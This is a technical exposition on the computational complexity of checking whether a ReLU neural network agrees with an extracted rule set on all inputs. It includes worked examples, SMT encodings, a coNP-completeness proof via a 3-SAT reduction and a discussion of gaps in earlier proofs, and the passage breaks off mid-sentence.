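# The computational complexity of deciding whether a neural network and a rule set agree on all inputs

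## What it means for a network and a rule set to agree

A neural network is a function that chains together many simple arithmetic units. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, so that its outputs fit a body of examples. The weights completely determine the network's behaviour, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the function does. People therefore look for a more legible version that computes the same function, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, a lookup table or a short program. Whether the two match on every input is a yes-or-no question, and theorists have learned a good deal about how much computation it can take to answer.

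Whether a network and a rule set agree matters most directly to researchers in rule extraction. For three decades they have written algorithms that extract rules from trained networks. Many of these algorithms are heuristics that involve randomness or over-approximation, and Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, knew of no earlier attempt to verify the extracted rules. Engineers who replace a large lookup table with a compact network face the same question, but they trust the table and have doubts about the network. The question also arises when someone claims to have reverse-engineered a network, that is, to have found a short program for what it computes, because the claim covers all inputs but the evidence is usually a test on samples.

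### ReLU networks and their linear regions

In a feedforward network, numbers pass from layer to layer without loops. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and adds a constant, the bias. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit") the unit then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output layer takes one more weighted sum plus bias and leaves it as it is. With L hidden layers the whole function is

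N = T_(L+1) ∘ σ ∘ T_L ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T_1,

where each T is a "weighted sums plus constants" map and σ applies ReLU to every component.

Here is a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs fill the unit square [0,1]^2. It has two hidden units, and it adds up their outputs:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2).

For any given input, each hidden unit is either on (positive output) or off (zero output). The activation pattern of an input is the record of which units are on. For a fixed pattern, the network computes a single linear formula plus a constant, because each off unit contributes zero and each on unit passes its weighted sum along. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. The small network has four linear regions when its inputs range over the whole plane.

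| ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2) | Inputs with this pattern | N(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > x2 and x2 > 0 | x1 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x2 > 0 | x2 |
| on | off | x1 > x2 and x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |

In the unit square, x2 is never negative, so the third region shrinks to the bottom edge and the fourth to the corner (0, 0). Only the other two regions have nonzero area, and they lie on opposite sides of the diagonal.

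*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which can give different counts even for tiny networks. One of its examples is a network with six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). This network has seven regions if every activation pattern counts, five if only patterns that cover some area count, and three if regions are instead the largest connected open pieces on which the function follows a single formula. Counting activation patterns is convenient for checking agreement because an algorithm can write down and test each pattern. A network with s hidden units has at most 2^s patterns.

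### Rule sets

A rule set is a finite list of conditions on the input, each with a stated output. A decision list checks the conditions in order and returns the output of the first that holds. A decision tree applies one test after another until it reaches a leaf, and each path to a leaf amounts to one rule. A lookup table has a row for every input, or for every cell of a grid.

Wurm writes a single rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a conclusion about the output, and says the rule applies to N if the implication holds for every x. Wurm sorts rules by the shape of their conditions. Propositional rules compare single inputs with constants, while oblique rules may use any linear inequality. An M-of-N rule requires that at least (or at most, or exactly) M items on a list hold. The shape of the conditions affects what a rule set can express. For example, a tree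 that splits on one input at a time uses only propositional conditions, so it can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a series of steps.

Agreement is defined only if the rule set gives exactly one output for each input under consideration. Overlapping rules must not contradict each other, and every input must match at least one rule. A decision list that ends in "else" automatically meets both conditions.

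The correct rule for the small network N is "if x1 ≥ x2, output x1; else output x2", so N computes the larger of its two inputs. Checking this takes two cases, and both use ReLU(x2) = x2, which holds because x2 ≥ 0 on the unit square.

- If x1 ≥ x2, then ReLU(x1 − x2) = x1 − x2, and N = (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1.
- If x1 < x2, then ReLU(x1 − x2) = 0, and N = 0 + x2 = x2.

These cases cover the whole square, so this is a complete proof of agreement, for infinitely many inputs at once.

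Suppose that an extraction algorithm gets the threshold slightly wrong and returns this rule: if x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1, output x1; else output x2. At the input (0.55, 0.5), the network outputs 0.55, but the rule outputs 0.5 because 0.55 is less than 0.6. This one counterexample proves that the network and the rule do not agree on all inputs.

### Three meanings of agreement

Requiring identical outputs can be too strict. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) distinguishes three relations between two networks, and all three also apply when a rule set R replaces the second network. Let D be the domain, the set of inputs that the claim is about.

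- Equal outputs: N(x) = R(x) for every x in D.
- Equal labels: N and R lead to the same decision for every x in D. A classifier with several outputs usually picks the label whose output is largest; with one output, a threshold does the job.
- Outputs within a tolerance ε: the gap |N(x) − R(x)| is smaller than ε for every x in D. With several outputs one has to say how to combine the gaps, for instance by adding them up or by taking the largest.

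The faulty rule shows how much these definitions can differ. Its outputs differ from the network's wherever x2 < x1 < x2 + 0.1, a band along the diagonal that covers 9.5 percent of the square. Suppose an output of at least 0.5 means "accept" and anything lower means "reject". The labels then match in most of the band. At (0.95, 0.9), for example, the outputs are 0.95 and 0.9, and both mean "accept". The labels differ only in a small triangle of the band, half a percent of the square, where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is below 0.5, as at (0.52, 0.48). The smallest tolerance at which the faulty rule agrees with the network everywhere is 0.1, because the gap between outputs in the band is x1 − x2, which stays below 0.1 but can get arbitrarily close to it.

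Two outputs can be close without getting the same label, and can get the same label without being close. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.499 and 0.501 get different labels, while 0.6 and 0.9 get the same one. Agreement also depends on how ties are handled. In Wurm's definition, a classifying network marks every output that attains the maximum, so it returns two labels on the rare inputs where two outputs tie for it. A rule set that always returns one label would count as wrong on those inputs.

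Exact equality of outputs is often impossible because a ReLU network is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in input makes only a small change in output. The output of the faulty rule jumps by 0.1 across the line x1 = x2 + 0.1 inside the square, so no ReLU network can equal it on the whole square. An ordinary decision tree, with a constant at each leaf, can match a ReLU network exactly on a connected domain only if the network is constant there. Claims about such trees therefore have to be about labels or allow a tolerance.

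Whether a network and a rule set agree also depends on the domain, the set of inputs on which they are compared. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) defines equivalence over an input space common to the two functions. The correct rule agrees with N on the unit square but not on the whole plane, since at (0, −1) the network outputs 1 and the rule outputs 0. Restricting the domain can also make a faulty rule agree. On the 121 grid points of the unit square where both inputs are multiples of 0.1, whenever x1 exceeds x2, it does so by at least 0.1, so in exact arithmetic the faulty rule agrees with the network at every point. A claim that a rule set "is" what the network computes therefore cannot be checked unless it specifies the domain.

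### Worst cases, certificates and completeness

The check took a few lines for two hidden units. Complexity theory studies how the work needed for such a check grows as the networks get larger. It does this through decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions with infinitely many instances. For agreement, an instance consists of a network (with rational weights, written out in digits), a rule set and a domain, and the question is whether the network and the rule set agree on that domain. The length n of an instance is the length of this whole description, not the number of inputs in the domain, which is usually infinite.

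The worst-case running time of an algorithm is the largest number of steps it takes on any instance of length n. A decision problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that its worst-case running time is bounded by a fixed power of n. Theorists treat problems in P as feasible. Cook (2022) acknowledges in *The P versus NP Problem* that this is only roughly accurate, since an algorithm that needs n^100 steps is useless even at n = 10.

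NP is about checking answers. A problem is in NP if every yes instance has a certificate, a piece of evidence that is short and quick to verify, and no instance whose answer is no has one. In symbols, there is a polynomial-time test V and a fixed power k such that w is a yes instance exactly when some y of length at most |w|^k passes V(w, y). The standard example is satisfiability. Given a formula such as

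(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (A or not B or D) and (not A or not C or not D),

can one choose true or false for each letter so that the whole comes out true? Setting A and B to true and C and D to false works, and anyone can confirm it clause by clause. Finding such a choice among 2^m possibilities for m letters is another matter. When every clause has three parts, as here, the problem goes by the name 3-SAT.

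The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers, rather than yes answers, have certificates. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is no, but it is far from obvious what short piece of evidence could prove that the answer is yes.

A single input on which the network and the rule set give different outputs proves that they disagree. Checking such a counterexample requires running the network once, applying the rules once and comparing the outputs. Whenever the two disagree, there is a counterexample with a manageable number of digits, though proving this takes a separate argument. Confirming agreement requires an argument that covers all inputs. If the domain is infinite, matching outputs on any finite set of inputs are not enough by themselves.

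Checking a solution can take far less work than proving that no better one exists, as a case from route planning shows. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could check the length, but researchers needed another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine to prove that no shorter trip existed.

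Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B also gives a fast algorithm for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability and 3-SAT are NP-complete. The textbook coNP-complete problem is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. Deciding whether a ReLU network and a rule set agree on all inputs is also coNP-complete.

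That status has two consequences, each depending on a conjecture that most theorists believe but nobody has proved. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm decides agreement for all instances. If NP ≠ coNP, then for any fixed proof format, some networks and rule sets agree but have no short proof of it in that format. Both statements are about the worst case, so an algorithm could still do well on most instances, or on the ones that people care about. The small network above, for example, was easy to check.

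### Where P versus NP stands

The question whether P equals NP is open as of December 2026. In a blog post of 3 December, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He is confident that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off.

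A series of results by AI systems changed Aaronson's mind, and two of them are close enough to P versus NP to be confused with it. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. In route planning, such a polynomial would encode all possible tours at once. A program that only has to decide whether a short tour exists need not compute that polynomial, so the algebraic result does not imply P ≠ NP.

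The other result bears more directly on neural networks. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed about 25 years ago, states that the worst-case time for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of studies rely on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with faster algorithms. The new running times still outgrow every polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new method will ever beat the solvers people already use in practice. But some published lower bounds for ReLU networks assumed the hypothesis, including running-time bounds that Stargalla and colleagues derived for counting linear regions, and those bounds are no longer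 supported. The coNP-completeness of agreement does not depend on the hypothesis.

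## Turning agreement into a search for one counterexample

We can decide whether a network and a rule set agree on all inputs by searching for one counterexample, an input on which they disagree, as long as the search always finds one if it exists. To do this, we write the disagreement as a set of conditions on an unknown input and determine whether any input satisfies them. If none does, the network and the rule set agree.

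### Writing the conditions down

The conditions for the network follow its arithmetic. The encoding in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* has one unknown for every input and every output, and two for every hidden unit: z for the weighted sum plus bias, and h for the unit's output. The weighted sums are linear equations. ReLU is not linear, but it is a choice between two linear cases:

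(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

The same encoding describes a second network in this way and then adds the condition that the two outputs differ. A rule set can take the place of the second network, because "if this condition holds, output that" is also a choice between linear cases. For the small network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) on the unit square, and the faulty rule with the threshold x2 + 0.1, the complete list of conditions is:

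- Domain: 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- Weighted sums: z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2
- First unit: (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1) or (z1 < 0 and h1 = 0)
- Second unit: (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2) or (z2 < 0 and h2 = 0)
- Network output: y = h1 + h2
- Rule output: (x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1 and r = x1) or (x1 < x2 + 0.1 and r = x2)
- Disagreement: y < r or y > r

A solver has to pick one side of each of the four "or"s. Suppose it picks both units on, the second case of the rule, and y > r. Then y = x1 and r = x2, which leaves x2 < x1 < x2 + 0.1 inside the square. The counterexample found earlier by hand, (0.55, 0.5), is a solution.

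With the correct rule, whose threshold is x1 ≥ x2, none of the 16 combinations has a solution, which proves that the network and the rule agree on the whole square. In eight, the second unit is off, which requires x2 < 0, outside the square. Four more require both x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2. In the last four, y and r are the same formula, so neither can exceed the other.

Each combination is a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For strict inequalities, the algorithm also maximises the gap and checks whether it is positive. But the number of combinations can double with every hidden unit.

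The formula stays short. Each weight appears once, in the equation for its unit, and each unit adds one either/or condition of fixed length. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that, in general, the length of such a formula need only grow in proportion to the size of the network. The number of unknowns varies by implementation. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* reports that comparing a network of 5,592,010 weights and biases with a copy of itself required 22,328,824 unknowns, or about four per weight or bias. The ratio was almost the same for a network with 7,960 weights and biases. The larger network has 4,000 hidden units, so the on/off choices in a single copy can combine in 2^4000 ways.

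The other meanings of agreement change only the last condition. For a tolerance ε, it becomes "y − r ≥ ε or r − y ≥ ε". For labels, suppose the network has m outputs and the largest output determines the label, with ties going to the earliest. The network's label then differs from a rule's label c if some output before the c-th is at least as large as the c-th, or some output after the c-th is larger. This condition has m − 1 alternatives, one for each output other than the c-th.

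### What each kind of rule set costs

A decision tree is the easiest rule set to fit into this scheme. The tree disagrees with the network at a leaf if the network gives a different output for some input that passes every test on the path to that leaf. Finding out whether such an input exists is a reachability problem, which means deciding whether any input that satisfies a set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another set. A leaf with a single number as its output needs two such queries, one for network outputs above the number and one for outputs below it. A leaf with a label needs m − 1, one for each other output that might exceed the label's output. A tree with k leaves therefore gives k groups of queries, which can run independently, and the tree agrees with the network exactly when none of the queries has a solution. Lookup tables over a grid work the same way,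 with one group per row, but a table that divides each of d inputs into g intervals has g^d rows.

In a decision list, a rule applies only to inputs that no earlier rule has caught, so the search has to include the negation of every earlier condition. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, give a toy list for recognising a plant, the common hollyhock:

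1. If it has deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves, yes.
2. If it does not have deciduous foliage, no.
3. If it has large flowers and a light green stem, yes.
4. Otherwise, no.

The last rule applies only to plants that have deciduous foliage, do not have heart-shaped leaves, and lack either large flowers or a light green stem, so it is less simple than it looks. The "either … or" comes from negating rule 3, since a plant can fail a two-part condition in two ways. If every rule has q parts, describing the inputs left for the i-th rule can take up to q^(i−1) separate linear systems. A formula can avoid listing these systems by using one true/false unknown per rule for "no rule so far has applied", and its length then grows only in proportion to the length of the rule list. The solver still has to work through the choices of which part of each earlier rule fails, in addition to the network's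 own choices.

If the rules are unordered, one can check each against the network separately, without negating the others. But one must also check that every input in the domain matches at least one rule, which requires negating all the conditions at once.

Writing out an M-of-N rule as ordinary rules takes one rule for every choice of M conditions from the list of N, which for 10 out of 20 makes 184,756 rules. Counting the conditions that hold instead keeps the formula's size proportional to N. Each condition gets a variable that equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the sum of these variables must be at least M.

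### Hard networks and hard rules

If a second decision tree replaces the network, agreement can be decided in polynomial time. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) gives an algorithm that checks every pair of leaves, one from each tree, that have different labels. The trees disagree if a single input can reach both leaves of any such pair, and agree otherwise. When each test concerns one feature, checking a pair only requires intersecting the ranges that the two paths allow for each feature. The total time is at most proportional to the product of the two tree sizes times the smaller of them. Zantema's *Decision Trees* (1998) had already given an algorithm for yes/no features whose running time is bounded by roughly the product of the sizes. Trees that test linear combinations of real-valued features need a linear program for each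 pair of leaves, but the total time is still polynomial.

An earlier method, by McTavish and colleagues, did far more work than necessary because it computed a shortest possible logical formula for each tree before comparing the formulas. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev built a family of trees on which this minimisation step takes exponential time, and they stopped a run on a tree of 45 nodes after 150,000 seconds (nearly 42 hours). Their own leaf-by-leaf comparison, written in Python and run on a laptop, took 3.7 seconds for two trees of 1,203 nodes that differed in one leaf, and 469 seconds for trees of 6,003 nodes. They chose the family to be hard for the older method, so the gap on ordinary trees may be smaller.

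So when a tree is hard to compare with a ReLU network, the difficulty comes from the network. This is true even for a single rule of the form "if these inputs have these values, the output is 1". Checking such a rule means deciding whether fixing those inputs forces the model's output to be 1, whatever the other inputs are. For models with yes/no inputs, Barceló, Monet and colleagues showed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that this check takes polynomial time when the model is a decision tree and is coNP-complete when it is a ReLU network.

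Some rule sets make the problem hard even when the network is trivial. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of conjunctions, such as "(A and B) or (not A and C)". As a rule set, it outputs 1 if at least one conjunction holds and 0 otherwise. A network with all weights zero and an output bias of 1 outputs 1 for every input, so the DNF rules agree with it exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem, and Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, list it among the questions about DNF that have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The problem is at least as hard for decision lists, because any DNF formula can be written as a decision list in which every conjunction leads to 1 and the final "else" leads to 0.

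It is easy to check whether a decision tree always outputs 1, because the tree has explicit leaves for output 0 as well as output 1. One only has to look for a leaf labelled 0 that some input can reach. A DNF formula describes only the inputs that get the label 1, and it can be very hard to find out whether any other inputs remain. Audemard and colleagues found the same difference in nine other questions about classifiers with yes/no inputs, such as how many inputs get the label 1 or whether some feature is irrelevant. All nine are tractable for decision trees and NP-hard for DNF formulas and decision lists.

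Converting the rules into a tree first does not solve the problem in general. Zantema gives simple propositions, one for each n, whose length grows linearly with n while the size of the smallest equivalent decision tree grows exponentially. A tree is still the better choice when the rule language is open and the rules fit into a tree of modest size, because the rules then no longer add to the search. The reachability queries against the network remain.

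### Wurm's four types of rule

In the 2025 paper on extracted rules, Wurm asks how the choice of rule language affects the difficulty of deciding whether a rule set agrees with a ReLU network. Wurm considers four types of rule. Three are the propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules described earlier, and their conditions may combine inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" in any way. The fourth is the monotonicity rule, which Wurm uses to give a precise meaning to fuzzy rules like "if x1 is big and x2 is small, then the output is big".

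A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, x and y. The "total" version requires, for a fixed matrix A, that a given output be at least as large at y as at x whenever Ax ≤ Ay in every component. The other version requires, under the same condition, that if a given label wins at x, it also wins at y. A suitable A can express the condition that y is the same as x except that one coordinate is larger. For the small network N, the rule "raising x2 never lowers the output" holds on the unit square, where N outputs the larger of x1 and x2. The rule fails on the whole plane, and the counterexample is the pair of inputs (0, −1) and (0, 0), since N(0, −1) = 1 and N(0, 0) = 0.

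Wurm relates the types to each other by reductions. A propositional rule is an oblique rule that tests one input at a time, and an oblique rule is an M-of-N rule with a list of one condition. Wurm turns a monotonicity rule into an oblique one by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating x and y as one long input. The requirement Ax ≤ Ay is then a linear condition on that input, and the conclusion compares two outputs of the doubled network. The translation takes linear time.

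Checking rules of any of the four types against a ReLU network is coNP-complete. The proof of hardness encodes 3-SAT in the network's weights. To show membership in coNP, Wurm describes a certificate that the network violates an M-of-N rule. It records which of the rule's conditions hold, which units are on, and on which side of each linear inequality the input and output lie. A linear program can then check whether an input matching this record exists. Checking rules that count conditions is therefore in no harder a complexity class than checking rules that compare single inputs with constants, although the counting may well slow down a particular solver.

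Wurm also treats Boolean networks, whose units output only 0 or 1 and whose weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1. The hardness proof for propositional rules works with any such network, so the difficulty comes entirely from the rules, as it does with DNF. The proof uses a rule whose condition is the 3-SAT formula and whose conclusion is always false, so the rule holds only if the formula has no satisfying assignment.

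### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

Every rule in a set can hold for a network even if the set determines little of the network's behavior. For example, the rule "if x ≤ 0, output 0" holds for both ReLU(x) and the function that is 0 everywhere. Wurm calls a rule set exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input, and consistent if at least one network obeys all its rules. Full agreement requires that every rule hold for the network and that the set be exhaustive. The set is then also consistent, because the network itself obeys the rules. Checking consistency can still reveal errors, because an inconsistent set returned by an extraction algorithm must be wrong, whatever the network.

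Wurm proves that checking either property, consistency or exhaustiveness, is coNP-hard for propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules, even though neither property involves a particular network. For consistency, Wurm takes a 3-SAT formula S and writes rules that require the output to be 0 everywhere and to equal the truth value of S at every input made up of 0s and 1s. The constant zero network obeys these rules if S has no satisfying assignment, but any satisfying assignment is a point where the rules require both 0 and 1. For exhaustiveness, the rules fix the output at 0 on a box for each assignment that makes S false, so any satisfying assignment leaves a box on which the output is not fixed.

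If the conditions of different rules are a positive distance apart and every conclusion allows at least one output, some ReLU network always satisfies all the rules, because its output can change in the gaps between conditions. Contradictions can arise only where conditions overlap or touch. Every constant function satisfies all monotonicity rules, so a set of these rules is always consistent and never exhaustive. For M-of-N rules, Wurm leaves open how large the smallest network that satisfies a consistent set may have to be. Without a bound on its size, the network cannot simply serve as a short certificate of consistency.

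### Why rules with fixed outputs pin down only constant networks

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive, a ReLU network that obeys it computes a constant function.

A finite rule set has finitely many conditions, which divide the input space into finitely many cells. The same rules apply to every input in a cell, and each rule's conclusion is a fixed set of permitted outputs, so the permitted outputs are the same throughout the cell. If the rules permit only one output at each input, a network that agrees with them can therefore take only finitely many values. But a ReLU network is continuous, and a continuous function on a connected space that takes two different values also takes every value between them, so the network must be constant.

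Wurm's own proof covers a slightly more general case, in which the rules might permit several outputs at some inputs but only one ReLU network function satisfies them all. If a network satisfies the rules and is not constant, there is a small box on which it computes a single linear formula with nonzero slope and on which each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. A few extra layers in front of the network can move each point inside the box in the direction of the slope, by half its distance to the nearest face, and leave points on the edge or outside where they are. ReLU units can compute this because they can compute a minimum. The altered network computes a different function, but on the box it produces only outputs that the original also produces there, so it still satisfies every rule.

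The small network N outputs x1 in the box where x1 lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4. The centre (0.7, 0.3) is 0.1 from the nearest edge, so it moves by 0.05, which changes the output at the centre from 0.7 to 0.75. A rule such as "if x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, the output is between 0.5 and 1" holds on the unit square both before and after the change. Finer rules only require a smaller box. Wurm does not know whether adding monotonicity rules could single out a network that is not constant.

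The correct rule for N, "if x1 ≥ x2, output x1; else output x2", describes a network that is not constant. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because its conclusions are formulas in the inputs, so the permitted output changes from point to point within a cell. Such a conclusion adds very little work to the search for a counterexample, since r = x1 is just one more linear equation. With one rule of this kind for each linear region, any ReLU network has an exact rule set. The theorem also doesn't rule out exact rules for a network's labels, because labels can change abruptly between inputs. Within each linear region, the inputs that get a certain label are those where one linear formula is larger than the others, so finitely many oblique rules can describe the labels exactly. In both cases the number of rules may grow with the number of linear regions, which can be exponential in the number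 of hidden units.

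## Why the question is coNP-complete, with or without a tolerance

Deciding agreement is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because every disagreement between a network and a rule set has a short certificate, and it is proved coNP-hard by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks.

### A certificate for every disagreement

The proof is easier if the certificate for disagreement is a record like the one Wurm uses for M-of-N rules, rather than the counterexample itself. The record lists which units are on, which of the rules' linear conditions hold, and whether the network's output is higher or lower than the rule's. Any input in the domain that matches the record is a counterexample, and a linear program can be used to look for one. Conversely, every counterexample determines such a record, so the network and the rule set disagree exactly when some record's linear program has a solution.

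For the small network N and the faulty rule with the threshold x2 + 0.1, one valid record is "both units on, condition false, network higher", which leaves x2 < x1 < x2 + 0.1, as before. To handle the strict inequalities, the checker adds a margin t and makes it as large as possible:

maximise t subject to x1 − x2 ≥ t and x2 + 0.1 − x1 ≥ t.

Adding the two constraints gives 2t ≤ 0.1, so t can be at most 0.05. It reaches this value at the input (0.55, 0.5). Because the best margin is positive, the strict inequalities have a solution, and the certificate is valid.

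### The gap in the 2017 proof

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the solver Reluplex and stated that the reachability problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. To show membership in NP, they used an input as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it and testing the constraints. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out that this argument is incomplete, because a certificate has to be short and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on how many digits the input might need.

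Such a bound does not always hold. Suppose x1 = 2 and each later unknown is the square of the one before. These equations are short, but their only solution has x31 = 2^(2^30), a number with more than 300 million digits. A ReLU network cannot produce this kind of growth because it never multiplies two unknowns together, but this claim needs a proof.

Sälzer and Lange repaired the argument by guessing the on/off state of each unit instead of the input. In 2021 they knew of no bound on the length of the input, but the extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that their repair supplies one. Once the on/off states are fixed, the input only has to solve a linear program with rational coefficients. By a standard theorem, if such a program has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. So if there is a counterexample,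 there is a short one, and the certificate that Katz and colleagues chose works after all.

The repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of hidden units. If that number stays below a fixed bound while the rest of the network grows, the number of activation patterns is bounded too, and an algorithm can try them all in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange conclude that reachability is easy for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units.

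Katz and colleagues left the mistake in a later, extended version of their paper, and it also occurs in the 2021 proof about agreement within a tolerance. Teuber, Kern and colleagues noticed the mistake in the 2021 proof in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) and showed that the same repair works there.

According to Wurm's 2026 paper, the membership result follows from a 1985 theorem by Sontag, which classifies how hard it is to decide statements about real numbers that use only addition, comparison and rational constants. "There is an input on which the network and the rule set differ" is such a statement, and its only quantifier is "there is", so by Sontag's theorem, deciding it is in NP.

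### A network that evaluates a formula

To prove hardness, one turns a 3-SAT formula into a network that agrees with the single rule "always output 0" exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The construction here follows Wurm's 2025 paper on extracted rules. Its building block is a function that clamps a number to the range from 0 to 1:

clamp(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

This gives 0 if z is negative, z if z is between 0 and 1, and 1 if z is larger. Suppose the formula has n variables and m clauses. The network has one input x_i for each variable and computes three kinds of value in turn.

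- Literals: a literal is a variable or its negation. The value of "variable i" is clamp(2x_i − 1), and the value of "not variable i" is clamp(1 − 2x_i).
- Clauses: the value of a clause is the clamp of the sum of its three literal values.
- Output: if the clause values are c_1, …, c_m, the output is ReLU(c_1 + … + c_m − (m − 1)).

On inputs that consist only of 0s and 1s, with 1 for true and 0 for false, each true literal has the value 1 and each false literal has the value 0. A clause has the value 1 if at least one of its literals is true, and 0 otherwise. The clause values therefore sum to the number of true clauses, and the output is 1 if all m clauses are true and 0 otherwise.

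The network also accepts inputs like 0.7, which are neither true nor false, so we must show that no such input makes the output positive when the formula is unsatisfiable. Rounding each x_i to 1 if it is greater than 1/2 and to 0 otherwise gives a true/false assignment. Since the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment makes every literal in some clause false. If one of these literals is "variable i", then x_i ≤ 1/2, so clamp(2x_i − 1) = 0. If it is "not variable i", then x_i > 1/2, so clamp(1 − 2x_i) = 0. All three literals, and therefore the clause, have value 0 at the original input. Each of the other m − 1 clauses contributes at most 1, so the sum is at most m − 1 and the output is 0.

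If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network outputs 0 everywhere and agrees with the rule. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the network outputs 1 on that assignment and disagrees with the rule. The network has only 4n + 2m + 1 hidden units, and a program can construct it in time proportional to the length of the formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding agreement would therefore give one for 3-SAT.

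The proof works when every input is restricted to values between 0 and 1. It also works when the inputs are unrestricted, because the rounding argument doesn't rely on those bounds.

### A worked example

The following formula has two variables and three clauses:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b).

The formula's clauses have two literals instead of three, which does not affect the construction. The only satisfying assignment makes both a and b true. The network has 15 hidden units. The table gives the clause values and the network's output for several inputs, then shows the effect of adding the clause (not a or not b) to the formula.

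| Input (x1, x2) | a or b | not a or b | a or not b | Output with three clauses | not a or not b | Output with four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

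At (0.9, 0.8), for instance, the literal a has value 0.8, b has value 0.6, and both negations have value 0. The three clause values add up to 2.4, and subtracting 2 leaves 0.4.

With three clauses, the output is positive exactly where x1 + x2 > 1.5. These points form a triangle in the corner at (1, 1) that covers one eighth of the square, and each of them is a counterexample to the rule "always output 0". With four clauses, every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and, by the rounding argument, the output is 0 at every point of the square.

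### Why the rounding argument matters

Inputs between 0 and 1 also caused a problem in the hardness half of Katz and colleagues' proof. Their network computes "not x" as 1 − x and the value of a clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its literals. This is correct if every input is 0 or 1. But at (0.5, 0.5), both literals in each clause of the four-clause formula have the value 0.5, so every clause has the value 1, as if the input satisfied the formula, even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

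Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with a filter,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

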